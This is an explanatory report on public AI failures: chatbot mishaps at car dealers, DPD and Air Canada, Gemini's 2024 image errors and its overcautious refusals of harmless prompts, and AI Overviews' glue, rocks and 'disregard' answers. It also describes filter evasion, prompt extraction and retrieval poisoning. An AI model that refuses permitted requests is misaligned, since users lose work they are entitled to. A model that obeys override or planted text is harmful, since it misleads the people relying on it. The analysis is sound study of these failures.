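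The Chevrolet and DPD errors happened because a general model answered requests far outside its task. Woolworths' stories, however, came from a script, and Air Canada's answer probably did too.

### Which failures did more harm

Failures in ordinary use did more harm to customers than failures that people provoked. After Bakke provoked the dealer's chatbot, he lost nothing and the dealer didn't have to give up a car. Moffatt overpaid by hundreds of dollars while travelling because of a death in the family, then spent more than a year trying to get the money back. The provoked failures drew larger audiences, partly because people could get the joke without the explanation that an error in a refund policy needs.

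The DPD case contains both kinds of failure. Before Beauchamp asked for a joke, the chatbot had failed to trace his parcel or connect him to a person. That failure probably affected many more customers than the swearing did, but it would hardly have drawn a million views without the poem.

Gal reports that further testing of Olive also turned up wrong prices for basic items. A language model has no access to current prices unless someone connects it to a live database. Shoppers may never notice a wrong price, whereas they can laugh off a story about a fuel cell. Gal adds that many Woolworths customers are budgeting carefully, and that Australia's consumer regulator had already begun proceedings against the company over allegedly misleading discounts.

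Harm to the companies is harder to compare. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 plus its own costs, while DPD and the dealer paid nobody but were mocked in front of millions of people. None has published an estimate of lost business.

### Is a provoked joke a defect?

Horwitz argued that the Chevrolet chatbot had worked as it should. Shoppers ask what to do about a brake light or how to book a service, he said, and "real shoppers don't do this stuff". The chatbot had disclosed no confidential data, and every chat carried a disclaimer. He also told Business Insider that anyone who wants silly tricks from a chatbot can get them. On this view, Bakke's screenshot shows little more than a user getting a chatbot to write what he told it to.

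Most of the public never sees that users provoked the chatbots. The Autopian's headline was about a chatbot that had "allegedly sold" a Tahoe, and the BBC's was about one that swore at a customer. Both articles describe the prompting further down. Beauchamp mentions in his own post that he had asked for the poem, but about the swearing he writes only that the chatbot "also swore at me". Even if a company is right about its error rate among real shoppers, it may still have to deal with what millions of other people believe about its product.

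A more practical reply, from Lei and colleagues, is that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this may foreshadow expensive failures such as Air Canada's. The general worry is reasonable, because a chatbot that accepts any price a customer dictates might also accept a refund term proposed in earnest. But Air Canada is a poor example, because Moffatt asked the kind of question the chatbot was there to answer.

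The tribunal's test helps separate the cases, although it has no force in California. Moffatt reasonably relied on what the chatbot wrote, but Bakke could hardly claim to have done so, because he had supplied the wording himself. The defence is therefore fairly strong on liability for the one-dollar Tahoe. It is weak for DPD, because the company itself blamed an error and its chatbot swore just after citing a rule against swearing.

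### What the firms changed

The most common remedy was *scope restriction*, which means limiting a chatbot to requests that belong to its task. A company can do this by tightening the system prompt or by putting a separate gate in front of the chatbot. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether each request falls within a given scope and, if it doesn't, rejects it or sends it elsewhere. A well-disguised out-of-scope request may still get through.

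Fullpath responded quickly. About a day after the screenshots spread, The Autopian tested other dealers' chatbots and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars, even when the testers tried to connect them loosely to cars. Fullpath also added a feature that automatically bans pranksters. The Watsonville dealer dropped its chatbot. According to CX Today, Woolworths also began to focus Olive more narrowly on customer support.

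Narrowing the scope has drawbacks, as the last two rows of the table show. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the instructions after each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused nearly all the disguised questions, but also more than four in ten proper ones. Filters can also be clumsy. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reported that the British bank Virgin Money apologised after its chatbot told off a customer for typing the word "virgin".

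Another remedy is to limit the chatbot to *fixed answers*, which staff write in advance and the software selects from. Such a chatbot can't improvise a poem about the company that uses it. But Woolworths' trouble came from fixed answers, and Air Canada's probably did, so they are safe only if somebody keeps them up to date. They are easy to check because there is a finite list of them. An employee could have compared Air Canada's text on bereavement fares with the linked page in a minute or two. Ars Technica found no chatbot support on the airline's website in the days after the ruling.

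The evidence that any of these changes worked is weak because it comes mostly from company statements and quick tests by reporters. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents and warns that a report of a response doesn't prove that the company carried it out or that it worked.

The remaining remedy is *handover to staff*. DPD already had people answering by phone and on WhatsApp, but its chatbot couldn't transfer Beauchamp to them. In October 2026 New York City proposed making handover a legal duty. Businesses that use automated customer service would have to disclose it and let customers talk to a person instead, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026). Their systems would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly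 giving irrelevant or incorrect information. City officials say the proposal targets "doom loops", a term that fairly describes Beauchamp's experience before he asked for a joke. The public can comment until December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

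## Google's pause of Gemini images of people, February 2024

DPD's chatbot embarrassed the company by writing a poem that hardly any customer would request. In February 2024, Google's Gemini made errors on much more ordinary requests, such as a picture of a Viking or a pope, and it seems to have made them often. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and began restoring the feature six months later.

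### Three weeks from launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024, the date on Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The feature was free and worked in English in most countries, according to Google's *Bard’s latest updates*, which also describes filters against violent or sexual content and images of named people. A week later, Google renamed the chatbot Gemini.

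On Tuesday 20 February, X user John Lussier posted "This is not good" about Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, he had asked for an image of a 1943 German "Solidier", misspelling the word on purpose to get past the filters. His screenshots appear to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms.

Lussier was probing, but other people used plain prompts. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which a request for a Founding Father of America produced four men in colonial dress, none of them white. The same account's request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. By Wednesday, people had made a game of such prompts. Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024) quotes one user who had not managed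 to get a picture of any "Caucasian male" and another who found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, amplified the posts.

Google admitted on Wednesday 21 February that Gemini was "missing the mark", and the next day it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. By then the New York Post had put one of Gemini's pictures on its front page.

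The screenshots are imperfect evidence because the Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced them. The claim that Gemini could not draw white people at all was too strong. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked it for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people, and it produced images of white people.

### The two causes Google named

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, published an explanation on Friday 23 February, titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

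The other cause, Raghavan wrote, was that the model became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

These causes explain most of the users' complaints. The missing exemption explains the images of the Founding Fathers, and the caution explains why, as Engadget reports, Gemini would make a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but refused to make one of a white couple, citing harmful stereotypes. Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* adds that on the Friday Gemini also declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. Raghavan gave no examples of overcautious refusals, so it's unclear whether he would have counted these.

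The two faults probably made each other worse. A user who got an implausible image of a Viking might have added the word "white" to correct it, and then been refused.

### How prompt rewriting works

In an image chatbot, a language model usually turns the user's request into a written description, and an image model (in Gemini's case, Google's Imagen 2) draws a picture from it. The company can change the description before it reaches the image model, without retraining either model.

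Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two guesses about what Google had done. It might have added hidden ethnic terms to users' prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have generated more images than it displayed, for example ten, and shown the four with the darkest skin tones.

Most reporting points to the first method. *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the trouble came from changing users' prompts without their knowledge. Solana, who relies on anonymous employees and is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes, gives the most detailed description in *Google's Culture of Fear*. According to these employees, Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. They said Google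 had trained that model on examples that another model wrote from several pages of diversity guidelines. A request for an auto mechanic would become several descriptions, such as an Asian mechanic and a Black woman with a wrench. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean rewriting prompts, further training or both.

OpenAI had done something similar. The analyst Dylan Patel tricked ChatGPT into revealing its instructions for the image generator DALL-E, which included "use all different descents with equal probability".

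Some arithmetic shows what a rule like that does to history. Suppose a system picks one of seven ethnic groups at random for each picture and makes four pictures per request. For a person walking a dog, every pick is fine. For a Founding Father, six picks in seven are wrong, so each picture has an 86% chance of being false. The chance that none of the four shows a white man is

(6/7)^4 ≈ 54%.

Under this rule, a set like the one in the viral post would be the most common result. Google's actual rule is not public, and the reporter's images of white engineers and teachers suggest that it was less uniform than this one.

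### Frequent failures in a rare class of prompts

The Gemini failure was frequent within one class of prompts, so it was not a tail failure, although that class made up a small part of all prompts.

If a class makes up a share w of all prompts and fails at a rate f, it adds w × f to the overall error rate. Suppose historical prompts are 0.5% of what people ask for and fail 80% of the time, while everything else fails 2% of the time for unrelated reasons. A random-sample test of 1,000 prompts would on average give this result:

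| Class | Prompts | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Everything else | 995 | 2% | about 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2.4% | about 24 |

If the historical prompts had failed at the same 2% rate as the rest, the overall failure rate would have been 2.0%. Chance alone commonly moves a count like this by four or five failures from one test to the next, so nobody could tell from the average that anything was wrong. The test would almost certainly include at least one historical failure, since the chance of having none is 0.996^1000, or about 2%. But somebody would have to look at the individual failures to notice that four of them were about history.

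Deliberately writing a few historical prompts would be quicker. If 80% of such prompts fail, the chance that five in a row succeed is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

Even with the right prompts, a test can miss the problem if graders check only whether a set of pictures shows a range of people. Gemini's racially diverse images of the Founding Fathers would pass with full marks. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which cites the Gemini case, therefore introduces a benchmark that measures both too much diversity and too little.

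Grading also takes some knowledge. The Washington Post points out that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, and that several of the cardinals then considered contenders for the papacy were Black. One picture of a Black Viking is therefore not clearly false. But a grader who sees one picture at a time could miss that a system hardly ever draws white Vikings, which is plainly misleading.

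The 0.5% and 80% figures are invented, as Google has published neither. If they are roughly right, the three quiet weeks after launch are a little surprising, because a million requests would have produced about 4,000 false historical pictures. Either people posted the pictures and the posts didn't spread, or the failures became more common shortly before 20 February.

### What Google knew before launch

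Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a video recorded at AGI House in San Francisco that "We definitely messed up on the image generation" and that it was "mostly due to not thorough testing". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported the remarks on 4 March in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*.

SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that the feature had passed several internal reviews, but Google had not tested every way it might give unexpected results. No product is tested that completely, so this explains little. Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess* cites insiders who told The Verge that the bad responses got past testing because Google was in a hurry.

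Solana's sources say that people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, Google released the feature despite knowing about the problem, and a larger test would not have helped. The claim is anonymous and unconfirmed, but it is plausible, because anyone trying the feature for an afternoon would probably ask for a king or a soldier. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Stratechery, called prompts about groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players "the base case, not an edge case". The hockey example suggests that the problem extended beyond historical prompts to any group whose real demographic make-up is uneven.

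### A fix for an older embarrassment

Google tuned Gemini in response to a real fault in image models, which learn from pictures and captions on the web and tend to reproduce the stereotypes in them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues, who found that prompts naming only an occupation or a trait produced images that amplified existing gender and racial disparities. When The Washington Post asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a person receiving social services, it generated only non-white people, although 63% of US food stamp recipients were white.

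In 2022, the Google researchers who developed the first Imagen model declined to release a public demonstration, partly because of concerns about social bias, according to the Associated Press. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) traces the industry's caution about bias to a decade of missteps, including all-white, all-male portraits of chief executives and the Google Photos labels that Alciné found. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E would vary the people it drew when a prompt gave no race or gender.

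Google's fix for an error that had already embarrassed the industry produced a new one. Testers could check for the old error by requesting pictures of a doctor or a judge and seeing whether the people varied, and Gemini might have passed that test easily. The missing test was on prompts where the fix should have changed nothing, such as a request for an 18th-century judge. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer in *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that the staff involved probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

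Meta's image generator also depicted America's founders as people of colour, in pictures reproduced in *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024).

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the side effect. They collected 756 groups of participants in historical events, such as the delegates at a congress, and used Wikipedia to establish each group's racial or gender make-up. (Two volunteers who checked a sample judged about 93% of these labels correct.) The researchers then asked image models to draw each group, with and without an added phrase encouraging diversity, and had software classify the faces. They could not include Gemini because Google had switched the feature off. For race, DALL-E 3 scored as follows:

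| Prompt | Accuracy on the largest group | Accuracy on all groups present |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% |
| With a diversity phrase | 72.2% | 56.4% |
| With the phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% |

The fall in the first column is more serious than it looks. A picture earns credit for each of seven racial groups that it correctly shows as the largest or not the largest. A picture with the wrong largest group can still get five out of seven, or 71%, so a model that was nearly always wrong would score close to 72.2%.

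The last row is encouraging because DALL-E 3 did better when a language model looked up who had been present and added this to the prompt than it did with no diversity phrase at all. Language models can also do some of this without looking anything up. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested rewrote "king of England" and "Viking" sensibly, although one from the French company Mistral asked for three female kings out of four, and ChatGPT asked for a female pope. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) examined 30,000 images from three image models and found that they often showed implausible populations for the period.

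### The political dispute

Many critics saw the pictures as evidence of Google's politics. Musk called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational". Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought at first that Google was merely afraid of bad press. After Gemini's text answers drew attention too, he blamed the company's culture and called for leadership changes up to and including Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* describes one such answer, that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. For *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former employees who also blamed the culture.

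Google said it had a reasonable aim but carried it out badly. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said the company had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). Lussier, whose screenshots helped start the row, similarly told his new followers that he supported diverse representation but objected to the lack of nuance.

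Google and its critics agree that the company deliberately made Gemini vary the people it drew. They disagree about whether the historically inaccurate images were an oversight or something the company's values made likely. The images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers support Google's account, since it is hard to imagine anyone with a diversity agenda wanting them. The refusals somewhat support the critics, because a filter that was merely too cautious should have blocked requests for a Chinese couple as often as requests for a white one. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, which may well be true, but he didn't explain why it refused some groups more than others. Brin said the company did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and that this was not intentional. The two explanations are more compatible than the argument on X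 suggested, because a company's culture could also lead to an oversight if staff who noticed the problem were reluctant to raise it.

### New launch rules and the return of the feature

Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported on 26 February that Hassabis expected images of people to return within a few weeks. The next evening, Pichai wrote to staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". In the note, published in Albergotti's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024), Pichai also promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more evaluation and red teaming.

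Brin said in the AGI House video that Gemini should already be "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". Engineers had presumably gathered many of those cases from the complaints, and improvement on known failures is weak evidence that Gemini would do better on prompts nobody had tried yet.

In April, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming and broader evaluations. He also moved some of the teams responsible for AI safety and ethics into Google DeepMind, closer to the people who build the models.

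The pause lasted six months instead of a few weeks. Google announced on 28 August 2024 that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3. The date comes from Android Authority's *Everyone can now try Google's most advanced image generator* (2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, only paying subscribers would get an early version at first, and only in English. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and red teaming, but it gave no error rate for historical prompts or any other kind.

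This time Google released the feature in stages, whereas in February it had opened it to most of the world at once. Free users still could not make pictures of people in October, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that they began to get access later.

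## Google AI Overviews in May 2024: glue, rocks and one in seven million

On 14 May 2024, three months after pausing Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, Google launched AI Overviews in the US. These summaries, written by a version of Gemini, appear above the ordinary search results and reached a far larger audience than the pictures had. Within ten days, they were notorious for recommending that people put glue on pizza and eat a rock every day.

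### From trial to viral week

Google had tested the feature with the public for a year before the launch. In May 2023 it let volunteers try the feature, then called Search Generative Experience, through Search Labs, its programme for experimental features. The trial had expanded to more than 120 countries and territories by November, according to Tom's Guide's *Google is testing generative AI in its main search results*. In March 2024 Google also began showing the summaries to a small share of US users who had not opted in, according to Search Engine Land's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface*.

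Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced the full US launch of AI Overviews in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024). Google released the feature in stages, but the last stage was very large. Reid wrote that people had already used it billions of times in the trial, and that hundreds of millions of users would get access that week.

Screenshots of the errors appeared about a week after launch. Digital Trends (2024) reproduces an X post from 22 May showing the glue answer to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza", and another from 23 May showing the rocks answer. By midday on 23 May, *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024) had called the glue answer "just the tip of its bad-idea iceberg".

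The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) describes screenshots of other AI Overviews with the false statements that Barack Obama was the first Muslim president and that Andrew Jackson graduated from college in 2005. By then, users were competing to post the most outlandish answer, and some faked their screenshots.

### How an AI Overview gets its answer

A plain chatbot writes from patterns it learned in training. For an AI Overview, Google's search system first finds and ranks web pages. The language model then writes a summary that the top results are supposed to support, with links to them. Engineers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation.

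On 30 May Reid published Google's account of what had gone wrong. She argued that because of this design, AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" the way other language models do. She said that when they are wrong, it is usually because the system misread the query, misread the language on a page, or had few good pages to draw on.

This defence is partly fair for the two most famous errors, because in both cases the model repeated something from a web page. But having a source doesn't make bad advice any better for the reader, and a link may make it more convincing.

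### Rocks: a joke on a geology company's website

A *data void* is a question that has little or no serious content about it on the web. "How many rocks should I eat?" is an example, because nutritionists have had no reason to write about it.

The Onion, a satirical newspaper, published an article in which invented geologists at Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock a day, hidden in peanut butter or ice cream for people who disliked the texture. ResFrac, a geological software company, reposted the opening on its own site as *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). According to a note added to the page later, the company did so because the article's photograph showed a geophysicist who advises it.

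Three years later, someone typed the question into Google. The search system had almost nothing serious to rank, and the reposted joke matched the question closely. The model then summarised the joke as advice and linked to ResFrac.

The repost probably mattered. Google could have excluded The Onion by its web address, but when the same words appear on the site of a company that works with rocks, any filter that rates pages by publisher would classify them as expert opinion.

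Reporters could reproduce the error, which suggests a high elicitation probability. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed an answer that recommended eating one to three rocks per day. A Fortune reporter got an answer about the minerals in "the right rocks" (Roytburg, 2024, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*).

### Glue: a bad comment under a good one

The pizza answer advised adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced this advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called Fucksmith. As an obvious joke, Fucksmith had suggested the glue for extra tackiness in a thread about cheese sliding off pizza. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes more of the comment, including the promise that glue would "add a little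 unique flavor".

The top comment in the same thread gave a sensible answer, "Too much sauce, bro", as Futurism's *In Deep Dish* noted. The search system had found a relevant page containing good advice, so there was no data void, but the summary included the wrong part of the page. Reid drew the same lesson in a June staff meeting, according to Goodwin's *Head of Google Search*, saying that Google has to understand "each passage of a page" and not only the quality of the page or site.

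Much of the coverage linked the glue answer to Google's agreement to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its content. That link is unproven. The Reddit thread had been on the open web for over a decade, so an ordinary web search could have found it without the agreement.

### What the tests missed

Google said it tested AI Overviews before launch with red teaming, evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of live search traffic. It attributed the problems that testing missed to millions of users making "many novel searches", some of which seemed designed to produce errors.

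The rocks question supports this explanation. Google said that practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread, and pointed readers to its public search statistics. If ten people a year had asked it, out of two billion queries a day, it would have made up about one query in 73 billion. A random sample of ten million queries would then have had about a 1 in 7,300 chance of including it. The billions of uses in Search Labs would not have revealed the error either unless somebody there had typed the question.

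Still, Google could predict that people would ask things nobody had asked before. The company has long stated that 15% of its queries are new to it, a figure that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) repeats. Testers could have guessed that satire would be a problem for a system that summarises the web, even if they could not have guessed the rocks question. They could easily have checked by typing in a few hundred Onion headlines as questions. Google has not disclosed whether its red team tried anything like that.

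The explanation works much less well for the glue. Cheese sliding off pizza is a common problem, and the old Reddit thread exists because people wanted help with it. The explanation is just as weak for another answer The New York Times described, about cleaning a washing machine. That answer had "chlorine bleach and white vinegar" in bold, which together produce chlorine gas, and instructions in smaller text to clean with one and then the other. It was less funny than the answer about rocks and probably more dangerous, because people clean washing machines and often read only the bold text.

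It is unclear why a year of trials didn't uncover the glue answer. Perhaps the answer appeared only some of the time, or the pages behind it changed shortly before launch. Volunteers may also have seen it and told no one, or told Google without result. Reid told staff in June, "No matter how much red teaming we do, we will need to do more."

### The figure of one in seven million

Google said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This figure counts only the policy violations Google found, so it is not an overall error rate.

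Google counted violations of its content policies, which cover answers that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden. An answer can be wrong without breaking these policies. For example, it would be odd to call the false date for Andrew Jackson's degree harmful or obscene. Google did not disclose whether it counted the glue or rocks answers. On accuracy, it wrote only that AI Overviews were on a par with featured snippets, the web page extracts it also shows above search results, and gave no percentage for either.

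The count also includes only violations that Google detected or that someone reported. The figure appears in a passage about monitoring feedback and outside reports, so it presumably comes from live use rather than a random-sample test. Such a test would need about 21 million queries with no violations to support the claim with 95% confidence.

Finally, Google divided by unique queries. If a million people type the same words, that is one unique query but a million chances for someone to read the answer. The two possible rates are

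share of unique queries = violating queries / all unique queries

share of views = views of violating answers / views of all answers.

If 7 million unique queries receive 70 million views in total and one of those queries gives a violating answer, the answer's share of views depends on how many people see it. The share is 1 in 70 million if one person sees it and 1 in 700 if 100,000 people do. In both cases, the violating query is one in 7 million unique queries.

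Measuring errors per unique query could make Google's error rate look higher or lower than measuring them per view. Before anyone posts a screenshot, a strange query may get fewer views than the average one, so the rate per view could be even lower than the published figure. After a screenshot spreads, thousands of people may type the same words to see the answer, which could raise the rate per view but would hardly change the rate per unique query.

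Even taken at face value, the number allows for a fair number of bad answers. One billion unique queries with AI Overviews could include up to about 143 violations:

1,000,000,000 / 7,000,000 ≈ 143.

Google did not publish the total number of unique queries or the period covered, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual number of violations. A hundred or so would be a good record for a product of this size, but still enough for a week of viral posts.

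### Faked screenshots

Google reported "a very large number of faked screenshots" and said AI Overviews never produced the dangerous answers people had shared about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression.

The depression screenshot seemed to show an AI Overview suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times had treated it as real and published a correction on 24 May, citing a Google spokeswoman who said it was fake. Quartz still described the answer as real in an article about Reid's post, a few lines above her statement that the screenshots about depression were fake. Reid later told staff that people had made templates for fake AI Overviews to get attention on social media.

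Screenshots were easy to fake because a search page is mostly text. Fakers could also invent any answer instead of waiting for a real error, so the fake errors may well have been more shocking on average than the real ones. Platformer wrote that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, but considered this almost irrelevant because nearly any screenshot was believable once Google had recommended eating a rock a day.

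Google advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. This is a reasonable first step, but it could not rule out a real error. Answers vary between tries, and Google was removing AI Overviews from the affected queries at the time, so a real error could disappear before anybody checked it. Google presumably has records that would settle most cases, but outsiders have only the company's word. Still, there seems to be no evidence against its denials of these particular screenshots, and its admission that the glue and rocks answers were real makes the denials somewhat easier to believe.

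### Fewer AI Overviews

Google announced more than a dozen technical changes on 30 May. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries that should not get an AI Overview, limited the use of satirical and humorous content, and relied less on user-written content where that could mislead people. It also restricted AI Overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions.

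Several of these changes make the feature appear less often. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) tested six queries that Google had chosen to demonstrate AI Overviews at the launch. By Friday 31 May, only one, about science projects for a 12-year-old, consistently produced an AI Overview. The other five included a question about getting coffee out of a carpet, so users lost some harmless answers along with the bad ones. Google told the newspaper that it was not pulling back from the feature in the long term.

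The wider measurements are harder to interpret. In the most quoted one, the marketing firm BrightEdge found that the share of queries showing an AI Overview fell from 84% to under 15%. Goodwin (2024) makes clear in *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* that the 84% refers to the opt-in version in Search Labs. Search Engine Roundtable quotes BrightEdge as saying the decline began in mid-April, a month before the launch. 9to5Google also noticed in launch week that Google seemed to have cut back already. Google disputed BrightEdge's data, telling Fortune that the firm had used a narrow set of queries that did not represent Google's search traffic.

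Other counts differ on how often AI Overviews appeared at first. Search Engine Roundtable relayed one from around the launch in which 14% of queries produced a summary automatically and another 28% only after the user pressed a button. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) cites an estimate of 27% early in the rollout and 11% by 12 June. Later that month BrightEdge recorded a further drop, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*.

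| Period | Share of queries with an AI Overview | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Search Labs trial | 84% | BrightEdge |
| Around the launch | 14% automatic, 28% on request | relayed by Search Engine Roundtable |
| Early rollout | 27% | cited by Android Authority |
| Early June | under 15% | BrightEdge |
| 12 June | 11% | cited by Android Authority |
| End of June | under 7% | BrightEdge |

These counts used different sets of queries, so the rows are not one continuous series. If the 14% is right for launch week, the share had hardly fallen by early June, but if the 27% is right, it more than halved in a month. The six demonstration queries are a tiny sample, but they are the clearest evidence of a cut after the viral week, because Google had picked them two weeks earlier to show off the feature.

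Showing fewer AI Overviews does reduce the number of bad ones. If AI Overviews appear on a share c of N queries and fail at a rate p, the expected number of failures is

Ncp.

Cutting c from 27% to 11% would remove about 59% of failures even if the remaining answers were no better. It would not change the one-in-7-million figure, which is based only on queries where an AI Overview appeared.

BrightEdge's breakdown by industry is a little worrying in this respect. AI Overviews had fallen from 36% of restaurant queries and 30% of travel queries in January to under 1% of each. On healthcare queries, where a wrong answer could do far more damage, the share had fallen only from 76% to 63%.

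### How news of the glue became a source for it

In June, Colin McMillen, a developer and former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an AI Overview that again suggested an eighth of a cup. This time the answer cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake, according to Roytburg. The Verge reproduced the result, but a day later 9to5Google could no longer get an AI Overview for the query and concluded that Google had disabled it.

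No reliable cooking source had published an amount of glue to put on pizza, so the question was another data void. Journalists then wrote dozens of articles about glue on pizza that included the quantity. When McMillen typed his question, those articles matched it better than anything else on the web, and the summary repeated the quantity without explaining that the advice was a famous error. BGR admitted to being part of the problem, since each new report added another page about glue on pizza.

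The language model was not entirely to blame. Android Authority could not get an AI Overview for the query either, but it got a featured snippet that highlighted "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article. Featured snippets don't use generative AI. Search engines evidently have an older weakness of lifting sentences from pages that quote them to mock them.

Roytburg compares the loop to Google bombing, a prank of the 2000s in which people linked a phrase to a web page until Google ranked that page first for the phrase. In the best-known example, the top result for "miserable failure" was George W. Bush's official biography. The two are similar, but the pranksters had to cooperate on purpose, whereas the journalists were trying to warn people.

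This loop probably harmed nobody, because hardly anyone who hadn't heard the story would ask a question that assumes glue belongs on pizza. Fucksmith's comment influenced AI answers by accident, but someone who plants text deliberately is a more serious concern. Researchers later found that one poisoned Reddit comment can influence AI answers to a whole group of related queries, and that 13 words of retrieved text can be enough to make AI agents output spam fairly consistently, according to 404 Media.

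### "Disregard" and "ignore" in May 2026

Two years after the glue answer, AI Overviews failed on searches for some common words. On 22 May 2026 an X user searched for "disregard" and, instead of a definition, got "Understood! I’ll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) found similar problems with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget", and adding "definition" to the search didn't seem to help. Most other words still worked.

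Futurism reported that one complaint about the loss of Google's dictionary got more than 200,000 likes and that the fault had lasted over a week. Google had announced a redesigned, AI-heavy search box that same Tuesday, so many people blamed the redesign. A spokesperson told MacRumors (*Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google*, 2026) that the fault was unrelated to the redesign and that AI Overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries".

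In a podcast interview that June, summarised by PPC Land (2026), Reid said Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, and the system treated some of the words as commands. Google has not published the text its model received, but it is easy to see how the mistake could have happened, because "disregard" on its own looks a lot like a message to a chatbot.

This is a different kind of failure from the rocks, because the model misread the query itself and better sources would not have fixed it. There was no data void, since every online dictionary defines "disregard", and links to some of them appeared further down the same page. Satire and forum jokes were not involved either.

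Google's 2024 defence, that the errors came from uncommon queries, is also much weaker here, because looking up a word is one of the most common uses of a search engine. Searches for the affected words may still have been a tiny share of all searches, which would make this case more like that of Gemini's historical pictures.

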